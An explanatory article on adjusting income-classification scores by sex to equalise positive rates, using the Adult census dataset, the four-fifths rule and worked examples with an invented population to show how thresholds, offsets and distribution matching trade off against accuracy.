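# Adjusting income-classification scores by sex: whether it equalises outcomes and what it costs

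## What is income classification, and how do its results differ between men and women?

Income classification predicts whether a person earns more than a set amount from facts such as age, schooling, occupation and working hours. Machine-learning researchers use it mostly as a test problem, usually with a threshold of $50,000 a year. The models label a much larger share of men than of women as high earners. One simple remedy subtracts a fixed amount from every man's score, or adds one to every woman's, so that the model labels both sexes as high earners at the same rate. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about this remedy, partly over how much it reduces accuracy and partly over whether anyone should treat two people differently by sex to equalise the rates.

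### The Adult dataset

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996). It holds records of 48,842 people, which Barry Becker extracted from US census data for 1994. Becker kept people over 16 who reported some working hours and an income above $100. Each record has 14 columns, including age, education, marital status, occupation, weekly hours, race and sex, plus a label showing whether the person's income was above or below $50,000.

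The Adult file's documentation did not identify the Census Bureau product it came from. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) matched its columns one at a time against the bureau's records and traced it to the 1994 Current Population Survey. They also counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that had used Adult, and built a larger replacement from newer surveys, partly because $50,000 was an unusually high income threshold in 1994. Researchers still use Adult. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026), for example, reports experiments on both datasets.

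The Adult dataset contains 32,650 men and 16,192 women. About 9,900 of the men (30.38%) and 1,800 of the women (10.93%) earn more than $50,000. These percentages are the two groups' base rates. Published figures vary a little because many researchers first drop the 7.4% of records with missing entries. After that cleaning, the group shares reported in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) imply base rates of about 31% for men and 11% for women.

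### Scores, thresholds and rates

An income classifier normally works in two steps. It first gives each person a score from 0 to 1, which is its estimate of the probability that the person earns more than $50,000. A married 50-year-old manager with a degree might score 0.8, and a 20-year-old shop assistant might score 0.02. The classifier then labels everyone whose score is at or above a threshold as a high earner. With a threshold of 0.5, only the manager would get that label.

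The usual threshold is 0.5 because no other rule gives fewer mistakes on average when the scores are the true probabilities and a wrong yes counts as much as a wrong no. The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning explains this result. A lender who considers a wrong yes worse than a wrong no should set the threshold higher.

Adding to or subtracting from a score can push it outside the range from 0 to 1. Subtracting 0.2 from a score of 0.1, for example, gives −0.1, which is not a probability. Statisticians therefore often convert a score p to its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which have no upper or lower limit. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a score of 0.9 about 2.2, and a score of 0.1 about −2.2. Any number on that scale converts back into a valid score.

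A small example illustrates the remaining measures. Suppose a model classifies 100 people, of whom 24 are high earners (about the proportion in Adult). It labels 20 people as high earners, 15 of them correctly.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group that really earns more than $50,000 | 24 of 100, or 24% |
| Positive rate | Share of the group that the model labels as high earners | 20 of 100, or 20% |
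| True positive rate | Share of actual high earners who get the label | 15 of 24, or 62.5% |
| False positive rate | Share of everyone else who gets the label | 5 of 76, or 6.6% |
| Precision | Share of those with the label who really are high earners | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| Accuracy | Share of all people whom the model labels correctly | 86 of 100, or 86% |

High accuracy can make a model look better than it is. A model that labelled no woman in Adult a high earner would classify about 89% of the women correctly but miss every woman who earns more than $50,000. Ding and colleagues report that a standard logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, is 85% accurate on Adult overall and 92.7% accurate on women. Accuracy is higher for women mostly because so few of them in the file earn more than $50,000.

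Calibration is a property of the scores before any threshold is applied. A score is calibrated if about 30% of the people who get 0.3 are high earners, and likewise for every other value. It can be calibrated within each sex, or only across the whole population. For example, suppose equal numbers of men and women get a score of 0.3, and 40% of those men but only 20% of those women are high earners. The combined figure is 30%, so the score is calibrated at that value for the whole population but not for either sex.

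### Why an accurate model labels more men

Even a model that made no errors would give positive labels to 30.38% of men and 10.93% of women, because those are the shares who earn above the income threshold. The rate ratio, meaning women's positive rate divided by men's, would be about 0.36. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) reports a ratio of 0.3597 in the true labels, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.343 to 0.377, so sampling noise does not explain the gap between men and women.

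For a model that does make mistakes, a group's positive rate depends on three quantities:

positive rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

If the true and false positive rates are the same for both sexes, the sex with the higher base rate also has the higher positive rate, as long as the model is more likely to label a high earner than anyone else. Le Quy and colleagues trained a logistic regression that comes close to this case. It correctly labelled 31.9% of women who earned over $50,000 and 30.1% of men who did, and its false positive rates were 4.8% for women and 5.7% for men. It still labelled about 13% of all men and 8% of all women as high earners. The model was weak, with 78.6% accuracy on data where labelling nobody would score about 75%, but it isolates the effect of the base rates well.

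Besse and colleagues trained four kinds of model on Adult (logistic regression, a decision tree, gradient boosting and a neural network). In the data, the proportion of women who are high earners is 36% of the proportion of men, and every model predicted a lower ratio. The models missed high earners of both sexes more often than they mislabelled low earners as high earners, and this imbalance was stronger among women.

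A threshold of 0.5 partly explains this. If 100 people each have a calibrated score of 0.4, about 40 of them are high earners, but the threshold labels none of them as high earners. Calibration also makes each group's average score equal its base rate, which is about 0.30 for men and 0.11 for women. A lower average doesn't guarantee that a smaller share of women than men score above 0.5, but a difference this large makes it probable. The threshold is then likely to miss a larger share of the women who earn over $50,000 than of the men who do.

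Another possible cause is the shortage of women in the data. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) lists this shortage and the link between sex and income as sources of bias, and concludes that any standard algorithm built only for accuracy will be unfair to women. Besse and colleagues tested the effect of the shortage by training on 16,192 randomly chosen men, to match the number of women. The results barely changed, which suggests that the difference in incomes between men and women matters far more than the shortage of women.

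### Why deleting the sex column does not help

Besse and colleagues removed the sex column so that three of their models could not use it, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. Both the rate ratio and the accuracy stayed almost the same.

The other columns in Adult carry much of the same information as sex. The relationship column, for example, includes the values "husband" and "wife". *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) considers a bank that deletes sex from Adult, trains a decision tree on the remaining columns and lends to people with high predicted incomes. The tree's first split was on relationship. Deleting that column as well would still leave marital status, occupation, education and hours. Le Quy and colleagues report about seven men for every woman among people who work more than 40 hours a week, compared with two to one in the whole dataset. Among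 highly educated high earners, they report at least five men for every woman.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this problem redundant encoding, and *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) calls it a redlining effect. Redlining was the practice of refusing financial services to whole neighbourhoods, often because of who lived there, so that address served as a proxy for race. Even if no single column is as revealing as "wife", *Classification* explains that many columns that each differ slightly between the sexes can together identify a person's sex with high accuracy, and that a model trained without the sex column can end up making essentially the same predictions as one trained with it.

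Some of these columns, however, predict income independently of sex. Someone who works 50 hours a week tends to earn more than someone who works 20, and that would be true in a population of one sex. A model that used hours only to predict pay, not to infer sex, would still label more men as high earners, because more men in the file work long hours. The experiment by Besse and colleagues does not separate this effect from the model's reconstruction of sex from other columns, although they favour the second explanation. The positive rates are the same under either explanation, but which one is right may matter a good deal in judging whether the model is doing something wrong.

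Le Quy and colleagues warn that deleting every column that correlates with sex might remove most of the information useful for prediction. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes unawareness, which means leaving out only the sex column, as generally insufficient because correlated columns remain.

### The 80% rule, and two legal ideas

Papers on this subject often compare the rate ratio with 80%, a threshold from US guidance on hiring. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate for one sex, race or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest rate for any group. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 70%, which the agencies would generally treat as evidence of adverse impact. If it hires 45%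 of female applicants instead, the ratio is 90%, and they generally would not.

The rule is a screening convention. Under the guidance, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) notes that the US Supreme Court has resisted any "rigid mathematical formula", but the paper still adopts the 80% figure as a working definition. A proposal to withdraw the guidance had gone to the White House for review by October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

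The rule does not mention income labels, and researchers apply it to them by analogy. Even a model that labelled everyone in Adult correctly would fail by a wide margin, with a rate ratio of 36%. To pass while still labelling 30.38% of men as earning over $50,000, it would have to give that label to at least 24.3% of women, more than twice the share who earn that much.

In law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex. A lender who requires a score of 0.6 from women and 0.5 from men is doing this openly. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification, though computer scientists often use the term for the rate ratio itself. If a lender requires 0.5 from everybody and so turns away far more women, whether this counts as disparate impact in law depends largely on whether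 the lender can show a good business reason for the practice. Feldman and colleagues note that an unequal outcome is not illegal in itself.

Because of this distinction, both obvious remedies have drawbacks. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) notes that deleting the sex column is often said to avoid disparate treatment. However, deleting it leaves the rates unequal. Adjusting scores by sex can equalise the rates, but it requires using each person's sex.

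### Predictions and decisions

An income label is a prediction and does not change what anyone earns. The Adult dataset already records each person's true income class. Besse and colleagues say that such a forecast does not discriminate by itself, but they study it because banks use similar methods to assess clients' credit risk. The label helps or harms people when a lender, employer or public agency acts on it.

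The effect of a wrong label depends on who uses it. *Few-Shot Fairness* (2024) lists judging creditworthiness, setting insurance premiums and designing welfare programmes among the uses of income predictions. Suppose the model labels a woman who earns $60,000 a low earner. A bank that lends only to predicted high earners would refuse her a loan she could probably repay. A welfare office that gives a benefit only to predicted low earners would pay her money meant for somebody poorer. Raising women's positive rate would get more women loans from the bank, but some women would lose their welfare benefit.

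## How does a sex-based offset work, and when does it equalise the rates?

The most direct way to raise women's positive rate relative to men's is to leave the trained model alone and adjust its scores before applying the threshold. Computer scientists call any such step after training post-processing. Let s be a person's score, let m be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, let b be the offset and let c be the common threshold. The rule labels a person a high earner if

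s − b × m ≥ c

For a woman, m is 0 and the condition is s ≥ c. For a man, it is s − b ≥ c, or s ≥ c + b. Subtracting b from every man's score and then applying one threshold therefore gives the same labels as a threshold of c for women and c + b for men. Conversely, any pair of sex-specific thresholds can be reproduced by applying the women's threshold to everyone and setting b to the men's threshold minus the women's.

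A designer could instead add b to every woman's score and apply a threshold of c + b to everyone. The labels would again be the same, because s + b ≥ c + b exactly when s ≥ c. Presenting the adjustment as a penalty for men or a bonus for women does not change who gets the label.

The rule keeps the order within each sex, so a man never misses the label while a lower-scoring man gets it, but it can reverse the order between a man and a woman. If 0.2 is subtracted from men's scores and the threshold is 0.4 for everyone, a woman who scores 0.45 gets the label and a man who scores 0.55 does not. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) uses the same device, a threshold that depends on the group, to equalise error rates instead of positive rates.

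### Setting the offset

The literature calls equal positive rates demographic parity or statistical parity. Anyone who knows each person's score and sex can reach it in four steps:

1. Choose a target rate, say 15%.
2. Take a sample of people whose records played no part in training the model. Find the score that 15% of the men reach or exceed, and the score that 15% of the women reach or exceed.
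3. Use the women's figure as the common threshold c, and the men's figure minus the women's as the offset b.
4. Apply the rule to another sample and compare the two positive rates.

Steps 2 and 3 do not require anyone's actual income, so a lender could set its thresholds from this year's applicants without waiting to learn what they earn. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that trains a model on labelled records and then sets the fairness adjustment on unlabelled ones.

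Poor scores make the labels less accurate, but an offset can still equalise the rates. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) shows that a more general procedure of this kind produces equal positive rates by construction, whatever scores it starts from. Even a model that assigned scores at random would have equal rates, so equal rates are no evidence that a model works well for either sex.

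### Two corrections in an invented population

An invented population of 600 men and 300 women illustrates the choice of target. The scores are calibrated for each sex, so 36 of the 120 men who score 0.3 are high earners.

| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 300 | 240 |
| 0.30 | 120 | 20 |
| 0.40 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 60 | 10 |

Adding up the scores gives 165 high earners among the men and 41 among the women, or base rates of 27.5% and 13.7%. With a threshold of 0.5 for everybody, the model labels 20% of the men and 6.7% of the women as high earners, a rate ratio of 33%. Here are two ways to equalise the rates:

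| | Men's threshold | Women's threshold | Men labelled | Women labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 120 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 140 |
| Correction A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 120 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 |
| Correction B | 0.575 | 0.35 | 80 (13.3%) | 40 (13.3%) | 120 |

Correction A, with an offset of 0.2, gives the label to 40 more women and leaves the men's labels unchanged. Correction B, with an offset of 0.225, takes the label away from the 40 men who score 0.55 and gives it to the 20 women who score 0.4. If the label decides who gets a loan, A leads to 40 more loans than before and B to 20 fewer.

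Both corrections fully satisfy the condition, so it gives no reason to prefer either one. Somebody has to choose the target rate on other grounds, such as how many loans the bank can afford or how much each correction reduces accuracy and precision.

A range of offsets would work in this population because the scores are clustered. No woman scores between 0.05 and 0.3, so in Correction A any women's threshold above 0.05 and up to 0.3 would give the same labels. A real model usually spreads its scores more evenly, so the offset has to be more exact.

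### Why matching the averages is not enough

Subtracting the difference between the sexes' average scores from every man's score equalises the averages, but not necessarily the positive rates. In the invented population, men average 0.275 and women 0.137, so the offset is 0.138. If the threshold stays at 0.5, a man now needs an original score of at least 0.638. The 40 men at 0.55 lose the label, and men's positive rate falls to 13.3%, while women's stays at 6.7%. The rate ratio rises from 33% to 50%, which would still fail the four-fifths rule.

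The shortcut fails because an average does not determine how many people score above a threshold. For example, raising the 240 women at 0.05 to about 0.223 would equalise the averages without changing any labels, because all of them would still be well below 0.5. Equal averages guarantee only that the gaps in men's favour and the gaps in women's favour cancel out over all possible thresholds. The gap can still be large at the threshold in use.

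The same mistake can occur inside a model's training. The optimisation methods that train classifiers can't easily work with a count of people above a threshold, so several methods instead require the model's average output to be the same in each group. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, show that a model can meet this substitute condition perfectly and still have very unequal positive rates. Their argument includes a short proof that adds the same constant to everyone's output. This leaves the difference between the two averages unchanged, but it moves people across the threshold and can change the gap in positive rates a great deal.

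They also trained models on a sample from the Adult dataset, varying the strictness of the condition and the complexity of the model. A stricter condition had no effect on the actual gap in positive rates for complex models, and helped only when the models were simpler. They attribute this to a flexible model's ability to fix the average by changing its output sharply for a few selected people, which hardly affects how many people get the label. Their own method keeps a convenient approximation in the training objective but varies its weight, from strongly favouring one group to strongly favouring the other, to find where the real gap is close to zero.

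*Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification* (Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon, 2019) calls equal average scores "mean score parity" and equal positive rates "thresholded score parity". Equal averages may be the right goal if somebody uses the scores directly, for example to set each borrower's interest rate. For a yes-or-no label, the offset has to be calculated from the score that the target share of each sex reaches, as in step 2 above.

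### Why one offset works at one threshold

Setting the offset correctly does not settle the matter for good, because users often change the threshold later. A bank may tighten its lending in a recession, for example. Suppose it keeps Correction B's offset of 0.225 and moves only the common threshold:

| Common threshold | Men's threshold on the original score | Men's positive rate | Women's positive rate |
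|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.325 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.475 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.35 (Correction B) | 0.575 | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 0.55 | 0.775 | 10% | 6.7% |
| 0.70 | 0.925 | 0% | 3.3% |

At a threshold of 0.55, men again have the higher rate, at 10% compared with 6.7% for women. At 0.70, women have the higher rate because the offset has pushed every man below the threshold. The rates are also equal at 0.25, but only because so many people in this population share the same few scores. In general, an offset chosen for one threshold equalises the rates at that threshold but not necessarily at others.

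In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) propose averaging the absolute gap between the groups' positive rates over every threshold from 0 to 1. They prove that this average equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two score distributions, which is the average distance that scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It also equals the expected share of people in the group being moved whose labels would change if the threshold were picked at random.

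In the invented population, the average gap before any correction is 13.8 percentage points. This equals the difference in average scores, because men's positive rate is at least as high as women's at every threshold. Correction B's offset removes the whole gap at a threshold of 0.35, but it removes only about half of the average gap, reducing it to 6.6 points.

### Matching the whole distribution

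To equalise the rates at every threshold, the two sexes need the same distribution of scores. Jiang and colleagues call this strong demographic parity. The usual way to reach it is to work with ranks. Find each person's rank among people of the same sex, look up what score men and women have at that rank, and give everyone at that rank a common score. A natural choice is the average of the men's and women's scores, weighted by the size of each group. In the invented population men count for two thirds:

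| Rank within own sex, from the top | Men's score | Women's score | Difference | Common score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.3% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 3.3% to 6.7% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 6.7% to 10% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 10% to 13.3% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 13.3% to 20% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 20% to 30% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 30% to 50% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
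| Last 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

A man who scored 0.55 and a woman who scored 0.30 have the same rank within their sex, so both now get 0.47. A common threshold of 0.5 labels 13.3% of each sex, a threshold of 0.7 labels 10% of each, and the rates are also equal at the other thresholds in the table.

Subtracting b from every man's score makes the two distributions identical only if men are ahead by b at every rank. The "Difference" column varies from 0 to 0.50, so no single offset is enough here. Multiplying men's scores by a constant as well as shifting them would also work if the men's distribution were a stretched or squeezed copy of the women's. That fails here because the top 10% of men all score 0.9 and would all receive the same adjusted score, while women at the same ranks have three different scores (0.9, 0.6 and 0.4).

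In *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022) build on this averaging with a technique called geometric repair, which blends the original score with the common score. A weight from 0 to 1 sets the blend. At 0 the scores stay as they were, and at 1 the distributions match completely. A weight of 0.5 halves the average gap over all thresholds, which in the invented population would reduce it from 13.8 points to 6.9. They want equality at every threshold because people who deploy a model tend to adjust the threshold as they learn what suits them, and this way they can do so without starting again.

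Whether matching entire distributions is worth the extra distortion depends on the use. Charpentier and colleagues, who study predicted amounts as well as yes-or-no labels, argue that it often sacrifices accuracy in places that nobody cares about. They point out that pay transparency rules are based on medians and quartiles, and that audits of lenders commonly compare approval rates at the cutoffs lenders use. Their method therefore equalises the groups only at a few chosen scores or ranks. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) also relaxes the requirement of identical distributions, on the grounds that it is nearly always impossible to meet exactly once usefulness counts too.

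If a bank uses one fixed threshold, an offset is enough to equalise the positive rates as far as its customers will notice. A bank with separate thresholds for ordinary and large loans needs an offset for each. Full matching makes most sense when the threshold changes often or when different users set their own.

### Offsets in probabilities and in log-odds

So far the offset has been subtracted from a probability, which can give an invalid score. Under Correction B, for example, a man's score of 0.05 becomes −0.175. Subtracting an offset from the log-odds instead always leaves a valid score. Correction B's thresholds of 0.575 and 0.35 have log-odds of about 0.30 and −0.62, so the equivalent offset is 0.92. Subtracting 0.92 from a man's log-odds divides his odds by about 2.5. A score of 0.05 then becomes 0.02, and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.78 instead of 0.675. If the model is a logistic regression,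 this is the same as changing its coefficient for sex. Researchers have also used census data to test a method that shifts a model's decision boundary for one group.

With the common threshold at 0.35, both offsets give the same labels. Any adjustment that keeps the order of scores within each sex is equivalent, at a single threshold, to using one cutoff for men and one for women. The two offsets give different labels when the threshold moves. At a common threshold of 0.7, the probability offset favours women, labelling no men and 3.3% of women as high earners, while the log-odds offset favours men, labelling 10% of men and 3.3% of women as high earners.

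Neither version is the best way to equalise average scores while damaging the scores as little as possible. Wei and colleagues measure the damage by log loss, which penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, and derive a formula for the best adjustment. For a model that uses sex, the formula has one constant for men and another for women. A constant of 0.5, for example, lowers a score of 0.1 to 0.07, a score of 0.5 to 0.38 and a score of 0.9 to 0.83. Probabilities fall most in the middle of the range, and scores of 0 and 1 do not change. The reduction in log-odds also varies. Because the formula keeps the order of scores within each sex, applying any single threshold to the adjusted scores is again equivalent to applying a separate threshold for each sex to the original scores.

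### Tied scores and drawing lots

Sometimes no pair of thresholds gives the target rate, because several people have the same score. Suppose a bank that uses the invented population's scores has money for exactly 140 loans, the number it made before any correction. Equal rates would mean lending to 15.6% of each sex, or about 93 men and 47 women. A men's threshold of 0.7 selects 80 men, and lowering it to 0.55 adds another 40. A women's threshold of 0.4 selects 40 women, and lowering it to 0.3 adds another 20. To reach the target, the bank would have to choose 13 of the 40 men who tie at 0.55 and 7 of the 20 women who tie at 0.3.

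One way to choose among people with tied scores is by lot. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (2021) proves that randomisation is sometimes necessary when post-processing for equal positive rates. Charpentier and colleagues add a tiny random number to each score before applying the thresholds, which has the same effect as a lottery. Ties matter most for models such as decision trees, which sort people into a limited number of categories and give everyone in a category the same score. If nearly all of a model's scores are different, the lottery would involve very few people.

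A drawback of lotteries is that two women with identical records can get different decisions. Small, Sokol and Manning (2023), in *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds*, object to a broader use of lotteries, which equalises error rates by drawing lots for everyone whose score falls between a lower and an upper threshold. They argue that the decision ignores differences in score within that interval even when the score is accurate, that the chance of approval jumps at the thresholds, and that members of one group may be unable to get the odds available to the other. Their first objection does not apply to a tie-breaking lottery, because everyone in it has the same score.

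Accepting slightly unequal rates is often simpler. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) gives an example, again for equal error rates, in which exact equality requires assigning some labels at random but a tolerance of 0.05 does not. The bank could do something similar by using Correction B to lend to 80 men and 40 women, leaving the money for 20 loans unspent, or by funding 40 more loans and using Correction A.

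### Equality on new people

An offset that equalises the rates exactly in one sample will not do so exactly in the next. Suppose a rule classifies 13.3% of men and 13.3% of women in the population as positive. In a fresh sample of 600 men and 300 women, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 2.4 percentage points about one time in three. In a sample the size of Adult, it would produce a gap of more than 0.3 points about as often. Estimating the thresholds from a sample adds further error. For their own method, Charpentier and colleagues prove that the expected error in the rates shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of unlabelled records, provided there are enough of them, so four times the data roughly halves it. This holds however good or bad the original model is.

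A worked example on the 1994 census data shows roughly how large these errors are in practice. MathWorks' *fairnessThresholder*, a MATLAB function, looks for a band of uncertain scores around the usual threshold. It labels all the women in the band high earners and none of the men. When the scores are probabilities, this amounts to an offset that puts the women's threshold at the bottom of the band and the men's at the top. In the invented population, a band from 0.39 to 0.61 would give the same labels as Correction B.

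The example trains an ensemble of decision trees on seven columns, not including sex or marital status, and accepts any rate ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. The function selected a band that gave a ratio of 0.970 on the validation data. The adjustment also worked well on a separate test file, where the ratio was 1.005, compared with 0.738 before the adjustment, and the error rate stayed close to 21%. Some of the difference between 0.970 and 1.005 may come from survey weights, which the example uses for the test figures but apparently not when selecting the band.

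Matching whole distributions is harder to carry over to new data, because it depends on estimates at every rank, including the extremes, where there are few people. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) reports a simulation that shows both this problem and the loss of accuracy. The simulation has 4,000 records in two equally likely groups, which do not represent the sexes, and the outcome is not income. Each record has five features with the same distribution in both groups, but belonging to one group adds 2 to the log-odds of a positive outcome, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

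They trained a logistic regression on 40% of the records, learned a rank-based adjustment of the log-odds on another 30% and tested it on the rest. The gap in the table is the largest difference in log-odds between the two groups at the same rank:

| Adjustment | Accuracy on test records | Gap on test records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7667 | 1.93 |
| Partial | 0.7458 | 1.26 |
| Exact parity on the calibration records | 0.7017 | 0.32 |

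The partial adjustment removes about a third of the gap between the sexes and lowers accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. The full adjustment lowers accuracy by 6.5 points and still leaves a sixth of the original gap on the test records, although the adjusted curves matched perfectly on the records used to set them.

The method can change scores differently at every rank, but the groups in this simulation differ by a constant 2 in log-odds, so apart from sampling noise the full adjustment is close to a constant log-odds offset. The figures therefore reasonably illustrate what such an offset does in the case that suits it best. They are not a good guide to how much performance is lost elsewhere, because Wang and colleagues used one random draw and one split of the data, and chose an adjustment that is optimal for squared error rather than classification. The loss would also be smaller if the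 groups differed less.

They report a similar remaining gap on real data from California, where they predicted the logarithm of income and compared white and non-white adults. Exact matching on about 62,000 calibration records reduced the gap on the test records by more than 90%, but not to zero.

Collecting more data reduces sampling error, but it does not stop the population from changing. *AdapFair* (2024) warns that thresholds which equalise the rates in one dataset may fail in another, and that a small change in a threshold can relabel many people if their scores are close to it. In the invented population, suppose that Correction B stays in place while the 20 women who scored 0.3 get better jobs and now score 0.4. Women's positive rate rises from 13.3% to 20%, and men's does not change. To equalise the rates again, the bank would have to repeat the four steps on recent applicants, or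 drop fixed thresholds and approve the same top percentage of men and of women in each batch of applications. With the second option, an applicant's result would depend on who else applied that month.

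## How much accuracy must be given up, in theory?

Correction A and Correction B both equalise positive rates, but they differ in accuracy. Each correction changes some people's labels, and each change lowers the expected number of correct labels by an amount that depends on the person's score. The sum of these amounts is the total expected loss of correct labels from that correction.

### What one changed label costs

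Suppose that a person's true probability of earning more than $50,000 is p. Labelling that person a high earner is correct with probability p, and withholding the label is correct with probability 1 − p. The difference is 2p − 1. A threshold of 0.5 already gives everyone the likelier label, so changing a label loses

|2p − 1|

correct labels on average. Changing the label of someone who scores 0.9 costs 0.8 of a correct label, changing it for someone who scores 0.55 costs 0.1, and at exactly 0.5 the change is free. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, derive the same cost and describe it as the model's confidence in the original label. They compare this with university admissions, where closing a gap between men and women typically affects applicants of borderline ability.

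In the invented population of 600 men and 300 women, a threshold of 0.5 for everybody labels 764 of the 900 people correctly. The costs of the two corrections are:

| | Labels changed | Cost | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 0 | 764 (84.9%) |
| Correction A | 20 women at 0.4 and 20 women at 0.3 gain the label | 20 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.4 = 12 | 752 (83.6%) |
| Correction B | 40 men at 0.55 lose the label and 20 women at 0.4 gain it | 40 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.2 = 8 | 756 (84.0%) |

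Correction B changes more labels than A but loses less accuracy, because the people it affects have scores closer to 0.5. However, it removes the high-earner label from 40 men, 22 of whom are high earners. Whether that is fair to them is a moral question that can't be answered by counting correct labels.

### The cheapest way to equal rates

A cheap change is not useful unless it also narrows the gap in positive rates. There are twice as many men as women in the invented population, so changing one man's label moves the men's rate by a sixth of a percentage point, and changing one woman's label moves the women's rate by a third of a point. Dividing the effect on the gap by the cost gives a ranking of all the possible changes:

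| Change | Cost per person | Gap closed per person (points) | Gap closed per correct label lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 men at 0.55 lose the label | 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.67 |
| 20 women at 0.40 gain it | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 20 women at 0.30 gain it | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 20 men at 0.70 lose it | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 240 women at 0.05 gain it | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 60 men at 0.90 lose it | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

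The gap to close is 13.3 points. Correction B consists of the first two changes, which close 6.7 points each and so equalise the rates exactly. No other correction loses fewer correct labels in this population. Correction A leaves out the men at 0.55 and has to include the women at 0.30, which loses twice as many correct labels for the same reduction in the gap. Taking labels only from men would lose far more, 28 correct labels, because 20 of the men who score 0.9 would have to lose theirs. Chen and colleagues use a similar ratio, which they call a bias score, to decide which labels to change.

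The same reasoning gives a formula for any population. Let t be the amount of accuracy worth giving up to close one unit of the gap, and let π be a sex's share of the population. Labelling one more man widens the gap in proportion to 1/π for men, so it is worth doing only if 2p − 1 is greater than t/π. Labelling one more woman narrows the gap, so it is worth doing even at a loss, as long as the loss is less than t/π for women. Rearranging gives the two thresholds:

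men's threshold = 1/2 + t / (2 × men's share)

women's threshold = 1/2 − t / (2 × women's share)

At t = 0, both thresholds are 0.5. Raising t moves them apart, and the designer stops when the positive rates are equal. In the invented population, where the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, t = 0.1 gives thresholds of 0.575 and 0.35, the same as in Correction B.

No other rule with equal rates can be more accurate than these thresholds. For each person, they select the option that scores better on accuracy minus t times the gap, so no rule does better on that measure overall. When rates are equal, the gap is zero and the measure equals accuracy.

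The smaller group's threshold moves further because changing one label has a larger effect on that group's rate. Men make up 66.8% of the Adult dataset and women 33.2%, so the women's threshold should move about twice as far from 0.5 as the men's. If the groups were the same size, both thresholds would move the same distance.

Raising only women's scores and leaving the common threshold at 0.5 usually loses more accuracy than necessary. Changing the classification of people whose scores are close to 0.5 loses almost no accuracy, but this approach makes none of those changes among men. A designer can still use a single offset, but should usually move the common threshold as well.

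### Where the result comes from

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that when groups must receive positive labels at the same rate, the best rule uses one threshold for each group. They studied pretrial detention, where a positive label means detention and the groups are racial. For any common rate, the best rule selects the highest-scoring members of each group, because replacing any of them with a lower-scoring member of the same group would make the result worse. They also proved that exactly one common rate is best if scores are spread over the whole range without ties.

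Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, extended the analysis to rules that only approximately equalise the rates, and again found a constant threshold for each group when the model can use group membership. Neither that paper nor the earlier one gave the thresholds as an explicit function of the remaining gap. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, gave this function in the formula above. They derived it from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result that identifies the most powerful statistical test with a fixed rate of false alarms. Equalising the rates is mathematically similar, with accuracy in place of the test's power and the permitted gap in place of the false-alarm rate.

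Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, write the thresholds in log-odds:

men's threshold = log[(men's share + t) / (men's share − t)]

women's threshold = log[(women's share − t) / (women's share + t)]

For the invented population with t = 0.1, these formulas reproduce Correction B's log-odds thresholds.

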